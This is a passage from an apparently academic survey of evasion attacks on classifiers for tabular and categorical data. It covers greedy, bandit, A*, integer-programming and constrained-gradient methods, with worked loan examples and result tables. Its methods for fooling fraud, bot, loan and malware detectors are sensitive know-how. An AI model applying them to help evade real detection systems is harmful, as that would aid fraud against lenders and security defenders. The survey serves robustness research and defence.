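Suppose a record has 20 columns with 10 possible labels each, and the attacker may change three columns. There are 1,140 ways to choose the columns and 9³ = 729 ways to relabel them, so 831,060 records differ from the original in exactly three columns. Greedy search first tries all 20 × 9 = 180 single changes and keeps the best. It then tries 171 changes to the remaining 19 columns, keeps the best, and tries 162 changes to the remaining 18. The total is 513 evaluations, or fewer if an early change succeeds.

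Greedy search is provably close to the best attack if the changes have diminishing returns. Let g(S) be the gain in the attacker's score from a set of permitted changes S. The function g is submodular if, for every set S contained in a larger set T and every change a outside T:

g(S ∪ {a}) − g(S) ≥ g(T ∪ {a}) − g(T)

If g is submodular, a change never helps more after other changes than it would have before them. If g also starts at zero and never falls as the set of changes grows, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that submodularity holds for some text classifiers under simplifying assumptions.

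The guarantee applies to the score, and a high score may not be enough to cause a misclassification. If the best attack raises the probability of the wrong class from 0 to 0.7, greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 0.44, which is below the 0.5 needed to change the prediction in a two-class problem.

The condition fails when changing two columns together gains more than the sum of the gains from changing each alone. Suppose a lender's model favours home-improvement loans, but only for homeowners. For a tenant applying for a car loan, changing only the purpose to home improvement or only the housing status to "owner" gains nothing, but making both changes gains 0.6. Changing the application from branch to online gains 0.1 by itself. With two changes allowed, greedy search chooses the online application first and then finds no other change that helps, so it gains 0.1 instead of 0.6.

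PCAA can find this pair because it changes all the probabilities together. If the housing status already has a 20% chance of switching, raising the chance of a new purpose gains 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 per unit of probability, which is more than the gain from the online application. This may be one reason PCAA outperformed the greedy searches.

### How attackable is a classifier?

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, extended the guarantee to classifiers that only partly satisfy the condition. They use the submodularity ratio γ, which compares the gains from adding changes separately with the gain from adding them together:

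γ = min over S and A of [ Σ_{a∈A} ( g(S ∪ {a}) − g(S) ) ] / [ g(S ∪ A) − g(S) ]

Greedy search then achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best gain, which is 63% for γ = 1 and 39% for γ = 0.5. In the homeowner example, the separate gains are 0 and the joint gain is 0.6, so γ is 0 and there is no guarantee. Wang and colleagues proved a higher lower bound on γ for smoother classifiers. They call classifiers with a high γ more attackable, although a high γ means only that greedy search comes close to the best attack, which may be weak.

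Their basic algorithm, forward stepwise greedy search (FSGS), is more thorough than the greedy search above because it tests each new change together with every subset of the changes already chosen, in case dropping an earlier one helps. In the example with 20 columns, this raises the number of tests from 513 to 180 + 2 × 171 + 4 × 162 = 1,170, and the multiplier doubles with every further round. *AdvCat* (2022) points out that most attacks on categorical data require white-box access or knowledge of the field, whereas FSGS requires neither.

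To save time, Wang and colleagues also built OMPGS, which uses the gradient to shortlist changes and then tests only those. The gradient does not reliably predict the effect of changing a category, but OMPGS uses it only to choose which real records to test. They tested both algorithms on IPS logs and on health records (EHR), where the attacker adds or removes diagnosis codes to change a prediction of heart disease.

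The classifiers were three versions of an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The first was standard, the second had all weights below −1 replaced with random positive values, and the third had only positive weights, which makes the attack objective submodular. The table shows the average number of changes OMPGS needed with a shortlist of ten. OMPGS had a success rate of at least 98% in every case.

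| Model | IPS accuracy | IPS changes | EHR accuracy | EHR changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.97% | 1.52 | 93.21% | 1.82 |
| Some weights replaced | 96.68% | 1.40 | 92.77% | 3.06 |
| Positive weights only | 88.67% | 1.01 | 92.95% | 1.47 |

The submodular model was the easiest to attack on both datasets, as the theory suggests, and it was also clearly less accurate on IPS. But the experiment hardly tests how greedy search handles interactions, because a single change was usually enough. FSGS (which had an hour to run, compared with a minute for OMPGS) succeeded on every record and averaged 1.00 changes in five of the six cases. The differences in the table therefore mostly reflect how often the gradient shortlisted a change that worked on its own.

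### Searching with a bandit algorithm

*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of evaluations further with an attack called FEAT, which treats each column as an arm of a slot machine with an unknown reward. The reward is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, plus a constant that keeps it from going negative.

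FEAT first uses the gradient to shortlist the most influential columns and tries each of them. It then repeatedly changes the column with the highest value of

average payout + √(α · variance · ln t / n) + ln t / n

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is how often FEAT has tried that column, and α sets the weight on exploration. The last two terms favour columns that FEAT has rarely tried. After ten rounds, for example, the final term adds 2.30 for a column tried once and 0.46 for a column tried five times. FEAT renews its shortlist after a number of rounds equal to a third of the budget.

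Bao and colleagues used IPS, EHR and two additional datasets, Yelp reviews and PEDec. PEDec describes Windows programs by 5,000 yes-or-no signatures. The table shows each attack's success rate and the average number of times it evaluated the model's confidence.

| Dataset and permitted changes | FSGS | OMPGS | FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 6 | 97%, 24,000 | 96%, 7,000 | 97%, 887 |
| IPS, 5 | 80%, 37,000 | 77%, 127 | 92%, 111 |
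| PEDec, 14 | 88%, 213,256 | 80%, 27,758 | 91%, 5,923 |
| EHR, 6 | 84%, 58,000 | 94%, 35 | 94%, 20 |

FEAT was also much faster, averaging 2.89 seconds per PEDec record against 435 for FSGS. All the attacks had a limit of 1,000 seconds per record, which may have hurt FSGS most. In the earlier study, FSGS had an hour and succeeded every time on EHR, although the classifiers may also have differed.

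Bao and colleagues prove that FEAT's regret, the reward it loses by trying inferior columns, grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. This bound compares FEAT with always choosing the best single column, so it doesn't show that FEAT finds the best combination. It also assumes stable rewards, although every change to the record can shift them. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this and support the assumption with measurements instead of a proof.

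FEAT needs the model's scores, and it needs gradients to build its shortlist. A variant that picks the shortlist at random doesn't need gradients, but its success rate on IPS was 74%. Bao and colleagues left attacks on models that return only a decision for future work. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) has since introduced such an attack, designed for tables that mix numbers and categories.

Every changed column counts equally toward all these budgets, whereas the graph searches in *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) can give each change its own weight.

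### Columns that cannot vary independently

PCAA, OMPGS and FEAT all let columns vary independently. An attacker can restrict the labels within each column, as Xu and colleagues did by allowing only synonyms in film reviews, but the methods have no built-in way to link one column's label to another's. Wang and colleagues explicitly left checking that altered malware still runs to later work. None of the success rates above therefore measures how often an attack succeeds while satisfying constraints between columns.

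Suppose an insurer's record lists France as the country and Lyon as the city, and the best attack changes them to Germany and Munich. If PCAA gives each switch a probability of 0.5, half of its draws pair a city with the wrong country. Moving both probabilities closer to 1 would produce fewer mismatches, but PCAA's objective does not favor matching pairs.

Bao and colleagues note that an attacker can add a rule to FSGS that rejects mismatched records, but greedy search can then miss feasible ones. If the original record is Lyon in France, changing only the country gives Lyon in Germany, and changing only the city gives Munich in France. The rule rejects both, so a search that makes one change at a time never reaches Munich in Germany, even though that record is feasible.

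## Finding the cheapest change by graph search and integer programming

A search that changes one column at a time cannot turn Lyon, France into Munich, Germany, because both intermediate records pair a city with the wrong country. An attacker can instead list the permitted changes in advance and let a single change alter several columns. Each change can also have its own cost, so the attacker can search for the cheapest feasible record that the classifier gets wrong.

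### Records as nodes, changes as edges

In *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues represent the permitted changes as a graph. Each node is a record the attacker can produce, and each edge is a change with a cost. The cost of a path is the sum of its edges' costs. A single edge can change the country and the city together, or change a loan's amount and recalculate the instalment. Every record in the graph is feasible if whoever built the graph knew all the rules.

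The attack uses A* search, a standard shortest-path method, to find the cheapest adversarial record. A* keeps a queue of records it has reached but not yet explored. At each step, it takes the record with the lowest value of g + h, where g is the cost of the path so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If the classifier gets this record wrong, A* returns it. If not, A* adds the record's neighbours to the queue. If h = 0 for every record, A* becomes uniform-cost search, which explores records in order of cost.

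A* always returns the cheapest adversarial record if h is admissible, meaning that h never exceeds the true remaining cost. Suppose A* were about to return a record that costs 40 when another costs 35. Some record on the path to the cheaper one would still be in the queue with a g + h of at most 35, so A* would have taken that record first.

### A search over four loans

Suppose a lender offers car loans of 8,000 or 10,000 and medical loans of 9,000 or 10,000, all for 36 months at 1% a month. Its classifier computes a linear risk score and rejects any loan that scores above 0. An applicant asks for a car loan of 10,000, which scores 3. Cutting the amount by 1,000 lowers the score by 2 and costs the applicant 20 euros in inconvenience. Changing the purpose to medical lowers the score by 1 and costs 15 euros. Every edge recalculates the instalment, although the score doesn't depend on it.

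Cutting the amount changes the score the most per euro, by 0.1 points. A loan with a score of 3 therefore needs further changes costing at least 3 / 0.1 = 30 euros. Dividing the score by 0.1 gives an admissible h for every loan.

| Loan | Instalment | Risk score | g | h | g + h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, car | 332.14 | 3 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 10,000, medical | 332.14 | 2 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 8,000, car | 265.71 | −1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
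| 9,000, medical | 298.93 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

A* starts from the original loan and adds two neighbours to the queue, the medical loan of 10,000 and the car loan of 8,000. The lender would approve the car loan, but A* doesn't return it yet because the medical loan has a lower total. From there, A* reaches the medical loan of 9,000, which the lender approves, and returns it at a cost of 35 euros.

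If h had overestimated the remaining cost of the 10,000 medical loan as 30 euros instead of 20, that loan's estimated total would have been 45 euros. A* would then have returned the 8,000 car loan, which costs 5 euros more than necessary.

### Where the estimate comes from

Kulynych and colleagues compute h as the distance from a record to the classifier's boundary when every column can take any value. If each edge costs as much as the distance it covers, h never exceeds the remaining cost, because the feasible adversarial records are only some of the points beyond the boundary and a path through the graph cannot be shorter than a straight line.

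For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w · x + b, the distance has a simple formula:

h(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖*

The dual norm ‖w‖* depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. If the attacker sums the absolute changes, ‖w‖* is the largest absolute weight in w. If the attacker uses ℓ2 distance, ‖w‖* is the ℓ2 norm of w.

For neural networks and other non-linear models, computing the distance or a lower bound on it requires much more computation. Replacing the model with a linear approximation around the record requires less, but it can overestimate the distance, so the guarantee no longer holds.

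Kulynych and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model that detects Twitter bots with 88% accuracy. They divided each numerical column into 20 ranges, and each edge in the search graph moved one column to the next range or changed one of the apps used for posting. On average, 2.2 changes were enough for the model to classify a bot as human. The smallest feasible changes that fooled the model were up to 26 times as large as the distance to the decision boundary, so a robustness measure that ignores feasibility can greatly overstate how vulnerable a model is.

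A* explored up to 32 times fewer records than uniform-cost search. Multiplying the heuristic h by 5 cut the running time by a factor of about 1,000. A* then guarantees only that the result costs at most five times the minimum, but in the basic attack every result still had the minimum cost. Hill climbing, which keeps only the best record at each step, has no guarantee but also found a minimum-cost record every time.

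The graph search by Kulynych and colleagues handled dependent columns poorly. They dropped three columns, including the ratio of followers to friends, because they couldn't recalculate them without the original tweets. They kept both the list of apps and the number of apps, but each edge in the graph changed only one column, so an attack could remove an app from the list without lowering the count.

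Kulynych and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by editing the object itself. The classifier was trained to detect from encrypted traffic whether someone was visiting a monitored website. Each edge inserted a dummy packet, and the software recalculated every column. This fooled the classifier on all 577 recordings, with 12 extra packets on average. But the number of added packets no longer matched a distance between records, so they had no admissible h and used hill climbing, which gives only an upper bound on the minimum number of packets needed.

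### What an attack costs and what it earns

In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue that the budget for an attack on tabular data should be measured in money. Image attacks aim for changes that people won't notice, but it is unclear whether anyone would notice a payment rising from $200 to $201, or a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone. A fraudster may not care whether the change is noticeable, but does care how much it costs and how much the fraud brings in.

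The utility of a successful attack is u = g − c, where g is the attacker's gain and c is the cost of the changes. A cost-bounded attacker spends at most a fixed amount ε on any record. A utility-bounded attacker requires a profit of at least τ, and so spends at most g − τ. If τ = $50, a fraudster can spend up to $150 to disguise a $200 payment and up to $1,950 to disguise a $2,000 payment.

Kireev and colleagues do not require the altered record to keep its true class. An applicant who spends money to raise their income may become a safer borrower, but the change still counts as an attack if it flips the classifier's decision.

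Their search, Universal Greedy, moves at each step to the neighbouring record v′ with the highest value of

( f(v′) − f(v) ) / c(v, v′)

where v is the current record and f is the model's score for the class the attacker wants. For card payments, they price a different device at $0.10, a different email domain at $0.20 and a different type of card at $20. If a new device raises the score by 0.02 and a new card raises it by 0.4, the search changes the device first, because it gains 0.2 per dollar instead of 0.02. Numerical columns can take only values on a grid, so the search may miss cheaper attacks between the grid points.

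Kireev and colleagues used three datasets: about 600,000 card payments, 300,000 home loan applications, and 3,400 Twitter accounts. The table shows success rates for two of them, averaged over logistic regression, boosted trees, and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. At break-even, the attacker spends no more than the attack brings in.

| Dataset | Lower budget | Higher budget | Break-even | No limit |
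|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 45.32% ($10) | 56.57% ($30) | 56.22% | 68.20% |
| Twitter bots | 80.24% ($1,000) | 85.35% ($10,000) | 21.63% | 87.00% |

The Twitter detector looks ineffective against an attacker with an unlimited budget, but most attacks on it would cost more than the attacker would gain. This result depends heavily on the assumed gain of one dollar for each of the account's followers.

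On card payments, the attacker's average profit ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. On home loans it was between $400,000 and $600,000, because Kireev and colleagues counted the whole loan as the attacker's gain. They also compared the greedy search with uniform-cost search, which finds the cheapest attack. The greedy attacks cost 1.8 times the minimum on average. The median attack cost the minimum, but a few cost over 100 times as much.

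None of these attacks had to respect links between columns. Kireev and colleagues say they avoided columns that depend on each other and treated the rest as independent. Yet the columns an attacker may change in the home-loan data include three yes-or-no flags, one for each pair of the applicant's registered, home and work cities, that show whether the two cities differ. Exactly one flag can never be "yes", because if two pairs of cities match, so does the third. If an applicant lives, works and is registered in the same city, changing any one flag produces an impossible record.

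### Relaxing the budget for adversarial training

The greedy search can need thousands of model evaluations for one record, which is too slow for adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues therefore train with PGD, after relaxing the budget so that PGD can work with it. They one-hot encode each category and set the cost of moving from vector a to vector b at

(cost of the cheapest switch) × ½ ‖a − b‖₁

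where ‖a − b‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. If a new card costs $20, moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) costs 20 × ½ × 2 = $20, and moving to the blend (0.5, 0.5) costs $10. Numerical columns have a price per unit, which can be different for increases and decreases. PGD's projection then keeps the total cost within the budget.

The relaxed cost is never higher than the real cost, so the training region contains every record the attacker can afford, along with blends that no one could submit. The model therefore trains against a wider range of inputs than it will face, although PGD may still miss the most damaging ones.

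Some costs become linear only after the feature is rescaled. For example, Kireev and colleagues assume that an applicant can pay $10,000 to share the credit history of someone with a perfect score of 1, which halves the gap between the applicant's score and 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. Replacing the score s with log₂(1 − s) makes the cost linear, because each halving of the gap lowers the new value by 1.

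Training against attacks was unnecessary on the Twitter bot data, because blanking out every column the attacker could change made attacks impossible and lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%. The same step would have lowered accuracy by seven percentage points on card payments and by more than twelve on home loans.

On home loans, training against a fixed budget did little to stop attackers who sought a profit, and in one case increased their profit. Training against profit-seeking attackers worked better. Even when the defender prepared only for attackers who wanted at least $1 million, the attackers' success rate fell by 40% with no loss of model accuracy. Kireev and colleagues recommend training against profit-seeking attackers when the attacker's aim is unknown, but the defender still has to estimate the attacker's costs and gains.

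### A tree ensemble as a set of inequalities

Tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, have no useful gradient, but an attacker who knows the trees can still compute the best attack exactly. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) translate the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. A solver then finds the smallest change to a record that makes the ensemble misclassify it.

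Suppose an ensemble has one tree, which first tests whether the amount is below 9,000. If it is, the record ends at leaf A, with a value of 1. If not, the tree tests whether the purpose is medical. A medical loan ends at leaf B, with a value of 0.5, and any other loan ends at leaf C, with a value of −2. The lender rejects loans that end at a leaf with a negative value, so it rejects the car loan of 10,000.

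The program has a variable for each test and each leaf. The variable p is 1 if the amount is below 9,000 and 0 otherwise, and m is 1 if the purpose is medical and 0 otherwise. The variables a, b and c show which leaf the record reaches. With the same costs as in the four-loan example, the program is:

- Minimise 20p + 15m.
- a + b + c = 1: the record reaches exactly one leaf.
- a = p and b + c = 1 − p: the amount test sends the record to the correct side.
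- b ≤ m and c ≤ 1 − m: the purpose test does the same for leaves B and C.
- a + 0.5b − 2c ≥ 0: the lender approves the loan.

If p and m are both 0, the constraints force c = 1 and the value is −2, which breaks the last condition. Setting p = 1 costs 20 euros and setting m = 1 costs 15, so the cheapest attack changes the purpose.

Each additional tree adds its own leaves and constraints, and the last condition sums the leaf values of all the trees. Trees can share tests, and different tests on the same column can be linked. For example, any amount that passes the test "below 9,000" also passes "below 9,500", so the program requires p₉₀₀₀ ≤ p₉₅₀₀. Together, the test results for a column show which interval its value lies in. All values in an interval lead to the same leaves, so the program needs only the cost of reaching the nearest edge of each interval.

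### Adding categories and the instalment

For a category with three labels, the one-hot rule becomes a single linear constraint on three 0-or-1 variables:

z_car + z_medical + z_wedding = 1

This prevents the search from blending categories or assigning two at once, so the result needs no rounding. Kantchelian and colleagues include an equivalent constraint for groups of columns in which exactly one can be 1.

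If-then rules, which are difficult for gradient attacks to handle, are also easy to add to an integer program. If t is 1 for a 60-month term and r is 1 for a rate of 1.1%, the inequality t ≤ r makes every 60-month loan carry that rate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists logical implications among the rules that integer programs can handle.

Enforcing a rule that links two numerical columns requires their actual values, not just the intervals they fall in. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) includes these values in an integer program designed to tell rejected applicants what they would have to change. The program expresses each column's value as a linear combination of its other variables. The rule that open accounts cannot outnumber all accounts can then be added as a single constraint,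 x_open ≤ x_total.

The instalment formula isn't linear, because it contains (1 + R)^T. But for a fixed rate and term, it reduces to a constant times the amount:

- I = 0.033214 · L for 36 months at 1% a month
- I = 0.022856 · L for 60 months at 1.1% a month

The attacker can therefore solve the program once for each permitted pair of rate and term and keep the cheapest result. Suppose the classifier approves every loan with an instalment below 300. The applicant must cut the amount from 10,000 to just under 9,032 over 36 months, which costs about 19 euros. The instalment on 10,000 over 60 months is already 228.56, so the applicant pays only for the change of term. If that costs 12 euros, the longer loan is the cheaper attack.

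### What an infeasible program proves

If the solver reports that no values satisfy all the constraints, then no adversarial version of the record exists, as *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out. If the program includes a budget, this result proves only that no adversarial version exists within that budget.

The proof that no attack exists still holds if the program leaves out a real rule, because leaving out a rule only gives the attacker more freedom. But the proof can be wrong if the program excludes changes that an applicant could really make, since an attack may exist among them. If the solver runs out of time without an answer, an attack may or may not exist.

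Running out of time is a risk because Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. They turn each condition into a tree that outputs 1 if the condition holds and a large negative number if it fails. The sum of the trees' outputs is positive only if every condition holds, so finding a record with a positive sum also solves the 3-SAT problem.

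The solver tries values for the 0-or-1 variables and discards branches that can't beat the best attack found so far. More or deeper trees mean more tests, which give the solver more combinations to rule out.

In the original evaluation, Kantchelian and colleagues attacked classifiers that distinguish images of handwritten 2s from 6s. They chose this task partly because pixels can vary independently, so the experiment did not test dependent columns. Boosted trees and random forests were the easiest of the seven models to fool. The researchers then trained a boosted model on over 11 million altered images, and after a day the solver was still searching for the best attack on it.

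### Faster searches through tree ensembles

*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) timed the program on 10,000 records from each of ten datasets, which included both tables and images. For boosted trees, it took between 7.7 minutes and 3.7 hours per dataset. For random forests, it hit the six-hour limit on six of the ten datasets.

Cascioli and colleagues noticed that attacks on the same ensemble tend to change the same few columns. They held all the other columns fixed, which removed many branches from the trees and made the program up to 25 times faster. If the restricted program is infeasible, an attack that changes one of the fixed columns may still exist. The restricted search missed an existing attack for 6.4% of records on average across their experiments. Running the full search whenever the restricted one fails restores the guarantee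 that no attack is missed, but loses much of the speedup.

Parmentier and Vidal reduced the number of 0-or-1 variables instead. Their integer program uses one for each level of a tree, so a tree with ten levels of tests needs ten variables, although it can contain 1,023 tests. The program found optimal changes within seconds for ensembles of hundreds of trees.

Another approach treats the leaves as nodes in a graph. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) connects two leaves from different trees if some record can reach both. If a set contains one leaf from each tree and every pair is connected, a single record can reach all of them. Veritas, from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), searches this graph with a heuristic. In tests by Cascioli and colleagues, it took between 6.4 seconds and 12 minutes per dataset on the boosted trees, but it searched for attacks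 within a fixed distance rather than for the nearest one.

The graph works because the columns are independent. Suppose instead that three columns hold the shares of a loan that go to a car, repairs and insurance, so they must add up to 1. Any two shares can be below 0.3, but not all three. If three leaves each require a different share to be below 0.3, the graph would connect every pair of leaves, even though no feasible record reaches all three.

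A defender can also train tree ensembles whose robustness is easier to verify. Calzavara and Prezza (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, train a restricted type of ensemble that can be verified in polynomial time. Verification took seconds, and the ensembles were harder to attack than ordinary ones but somewhat less accurate on unaltered records.

The best solver depends on the ensemble. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compared exact methods on ten tabular datasets, including the Adult census records and German credit data. Constraint programming, which repeatedly removes values that can't be part of a solution, performed best overall. A method based on logical formulas did particularly well on random forests in which each tree casts a single vote. Integer programming remained competitive when the same program could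 be reused for many records.

Their constraint program stores only the interval of each numerical column, so including the instalment formula would require additional variables for the exact values.

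## Constraints as penalties and repairs in C-PGD and CAPGD

An integer program can enforce the instalment formula exactly, but the attacker must also write the classifier as a set of inequalities, and the solver can take hours. C-PGD (Constrained Projected Gradient Descent) follows the classifier's gradient instead. Simonetto and colleagues introduced it in their 2021 framework and published a stronger successor, CAPGD, in 2024. Both attacks handle the constraints by subtracting a penalty from the loss for each broken rule and recomputing some columns from others.

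### A language for writing rules

The framework starts with a small language for the rules of a dataset:

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

The first line defines a rule ω. A rule can join two others with "and" (∧) or "or" (∨), compare two expressions, or require a column f to take one of several listed values. The symbol ⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. The second line defines an expression ψ, which can be a constant c, a column's current value f, a column's value in the original record xᵢ, or two expressions combined by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing.

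Rules can use original values to limit the direction of a change. In the botnet data, for example, an attacker cannot reduce the number of connections, so the rule for that column is f ≥ xᵢ.

The language has no "if-then", but "or" can replace it. For example, one rule in a dataset of web addresses requires any address that contains "http" to contain a slash, which can be written as "either the count of 'http' is 0 or the count of slashes is above 0". The language also has no operator for powers, but (1 + R)^T can be written as repeated multiplication once the term T is fixed. The instalment rule therefore needs one version of the formula for each term. Either the term is 36 months and the instalment follows the 36-month formula, or the term is 60 months and it follows the 60-month formula.

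### Turning rules into penalties

A penalty function is zero when a rule holds and grows with the size of the violation. Each construct in the language has its own penalty. The symbol τ stands for a tiny positive number such as 0.00001.

| Rule | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | gap between ψ₁ and ψ₂ | instalment of 332.14 instead of 335.46: 3.32 |
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) | 21 open accounts out of 20: 1 |
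| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ) | a value of 20 that must be below 20: τ |
| f ∈ list | gap to the nearest listed value | term of 42 months instead of 36 or 60: 6 |
| ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | sum of the two penalties | both the 42-month term and the 21 accounts: 7 |
| ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | smaller of the two penalties | "http" twice and no slash: τ |

In the first example, an attacker has raised the amount of a 36-month loan from 10,000 to 10,100 without changing the instalment. The penalty is 3.32, and it has a slope at this point, so it can guide a gradient attack. Raising the instalment by 1 lowers the penalty by 1, while lowering the amount by 1 lowers it by 0.033, so part of the penalty's effect is to push the amount back towards 10,000.

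The last example shows a weakness of strict inequalities. The penalty disappears once the address has 0.00001 slashes, and rounding to a whole number then breaks the rule again. Requiring at least one slash would avoid this.

Rules with "or" create a different difficulty. The penalty for a term that must be 36 or 60 is zero at both values and rises to 12 at 48 months. From 40 months, the slope leads back to 36, so an attack that starts at 36 has to climb over the peak to reach 60. A function with two separate valleys like this is not convex. C-PGD therefore puts only the convex penalties into its objective and leaves the other rules to a repair function R. Its update is

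x^(t+1) = Π( R( x^(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ Loss − Σ ∇ₓ penalty ) ) )

As in PGD, α is the step size and Π returns the record to the permitted distance.

### Penalties and loss on one scale

C-PGD maximises the loss minus the unweighted sum of the penalties, so the balance between the two depends on the units. Suppose instalments span 1,400 euros, and lowering the instalment across that whole range would raise the loss by 3. Each euro then adds about 0.002 to the loss, while breaking the instalment formula adds 1 per euro to the penalty. The attack therefore keeps the instalment correct. If the penalty uses a scale from 0 to 1 instead, the same change adds 3 to the loss and 1 to the penalty, so the attack breaks the formula.

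Simonetto and colleagues assume in their framework that every column runs from 0 to 1, but they state some of their rules, such as the limit of 1,500 bytes per packet, in the original units.

Even a well-balanced penalty rarely satisfies an equation exactly. With α = 0.01, each step moves the instalment by 14. One step takes it from 332.14 to 346.14, which is 10.68 above the required 335.46, and the next takes it back. The attack never reaches the required value as long as the amount and the step size stay the same. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that optimisation alone does not make the two sides of an equation equal.

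### Repairing a record

Repair recomputes a column from the columns that determine it. For the loan of 10,100, it sets the instalment directly to 335.46. CAPGD goes through the rules one by one, and if a broken rule is an equation with a single column on the left, it sets that column to the value of the right-hand side. The result satisfies the constraints on ranges, types and immutable columns, but it can still violate other relational constraints.

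The order of the rules can change the result, because CAPGD applies each rule only once per repair. For example, another column might hold the instalment divided by a monthly income of 2,000. If CAPGD repairs this ratio before the instalment, it uses the old instalment and gets 0.1661 instead of 0.1677.

A repair can also undo the misclassification. Suppose a classifier approves every loan with an instalment below 300. An attack on the 10,000 loan lowers the instalment to 295, and the classifier approves it. The repair then restores the instalment to 332.14, and the classifier rejects the loan again.

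A repair can take a record outside the perturbation budget. If loan amounts have a range of 40,000, raising the loan from 10,000 to 30,000 uses up an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The repair then raises the instalment by 664.29, or 0.47 of its range, which increases the total distance to 0.69.

Projecting the row back shrinks every change by the same proportion. Linear equations still hold afterwards, because if the original and repaired rows both satisfy one, so does every row on the straight line between them. Ratio constraints can break, however. Suppose a column holds the number of records per month, and an attack changes 2 records in 10 months (0.2) to 6 records in 20 months (0.3). Halving every change gives 4 records, 15 months and 0.25 in the ratio column, but the correct ratio is 4/15, or about 0.267.

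The 2021 version of C-PGD repairs constraint violations before projecting the example onto the perturbation budget, so the projection can break a constraint that the repair has just fixed. CAPGD repairs after projecting, so its output can exceed the budget, and the attack then counts as a failure.

### PGD, a solver and C-PGD

Simonetto and colleagues tested C-PGD in 2021 on two neural networks, one for the Lending Club loans and one for botnet traffic. They attacked 4,000 loans with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 and 389 botnet records with a budget of 4. They also tested plain PGD, both alone and followed by Gurobi, a commercial solver. Gurobi searched for a record close to PGD's output that satisfied every rule and stayed within the budget.

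| Data | Attack | Feasible and within budget | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD, then Gurobi | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| Botnet | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet | PGD, then Gurobi | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet | C-PGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |

On botnet traffic, Gurobi made every record feasible, but the network classified all of them correctly again. This can happen because the solver's task includes the feasibility rules but not the classifier. Suppose PGD attacks the lender who approves instalments below 300, and returns a loan of 10,000 with an instalment of 295. On the rescaled columns, the nearest loan that satisfies the formula is 9,470 with an instalment of 314.54, which the lender rejects. A loan of 9,000 with an instalment of 298.93 would have succeeded and was only slightly further away,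 but nothing in the solver's task favoured it. The integer programs for tree ensembles avoid this problem because they include the classifier's decision as a constraint.

On the loan data, Gurobi usually failed to return a feasible record. Simonetto and colleagues say it could not find a solution given the size of the budget. But the original application satisfies every rule at a distance of zero, so a solution should always have existed. The solver may have had trouble with the dataset's seven non-linear rules.

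C-PGD succeeded on 394 of the loans (9.85%). If feasibility and misclassification had been independent, about 13.6% of the loans would have met both conditions, so the two goals seem to have conflicted. More iterations raised the success rate only slightly, from 8.88% after 500 to 9.85% after 1,000 and 10.75% after 2,000.

The penalties made C-PGD worse than PGD at fooling the botnet-detection network, and C-PGD still produced no feasible record. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the 360 relational constraints, which add many penalty terms whose gradients can point in opposite directions. Their evolutionary search, MoEvA2, succeeded on every botnet record, so C-PGD's failure does not show that the network was robust.

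### Extra columns as a defence

Because C-PGD works poorly with rules that have no useful gradient, Simonetto and colleagues tried adding such rules as a defence. They took pairs of important columns and added a yes-or-no column for each pair. This column is 1 if exactly one of the two values is at or above its column's average.

Suppose the average loan is 15,000 and the average monthly income is 5,000. An applicant with an income of 4,000 who asks for 16,000 gets a 1 in the new column, because only the amount is above average. If an attack lowers the amount to 14,000, both values are below average and the column must change to 0. The rule's output jumps at the average, so its slope can't be used to predict the change.

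After the researchers retrained the loan network with these columns, C-PGD's success rate fell from 9.85% to zero. Retraining on C-PGD's own adversarial examples had lowered it only to 8.78%. But the defence depends on the attacker relying on gradients. MoEvA2, which doesn't need them, still succeeded on 80.43% of the loans. An attacker could also recompute each new column after every change, since other columns fully determine it. The attack would then fail only if the recomputed columns restored the correct classification.

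### How CAPGD searches

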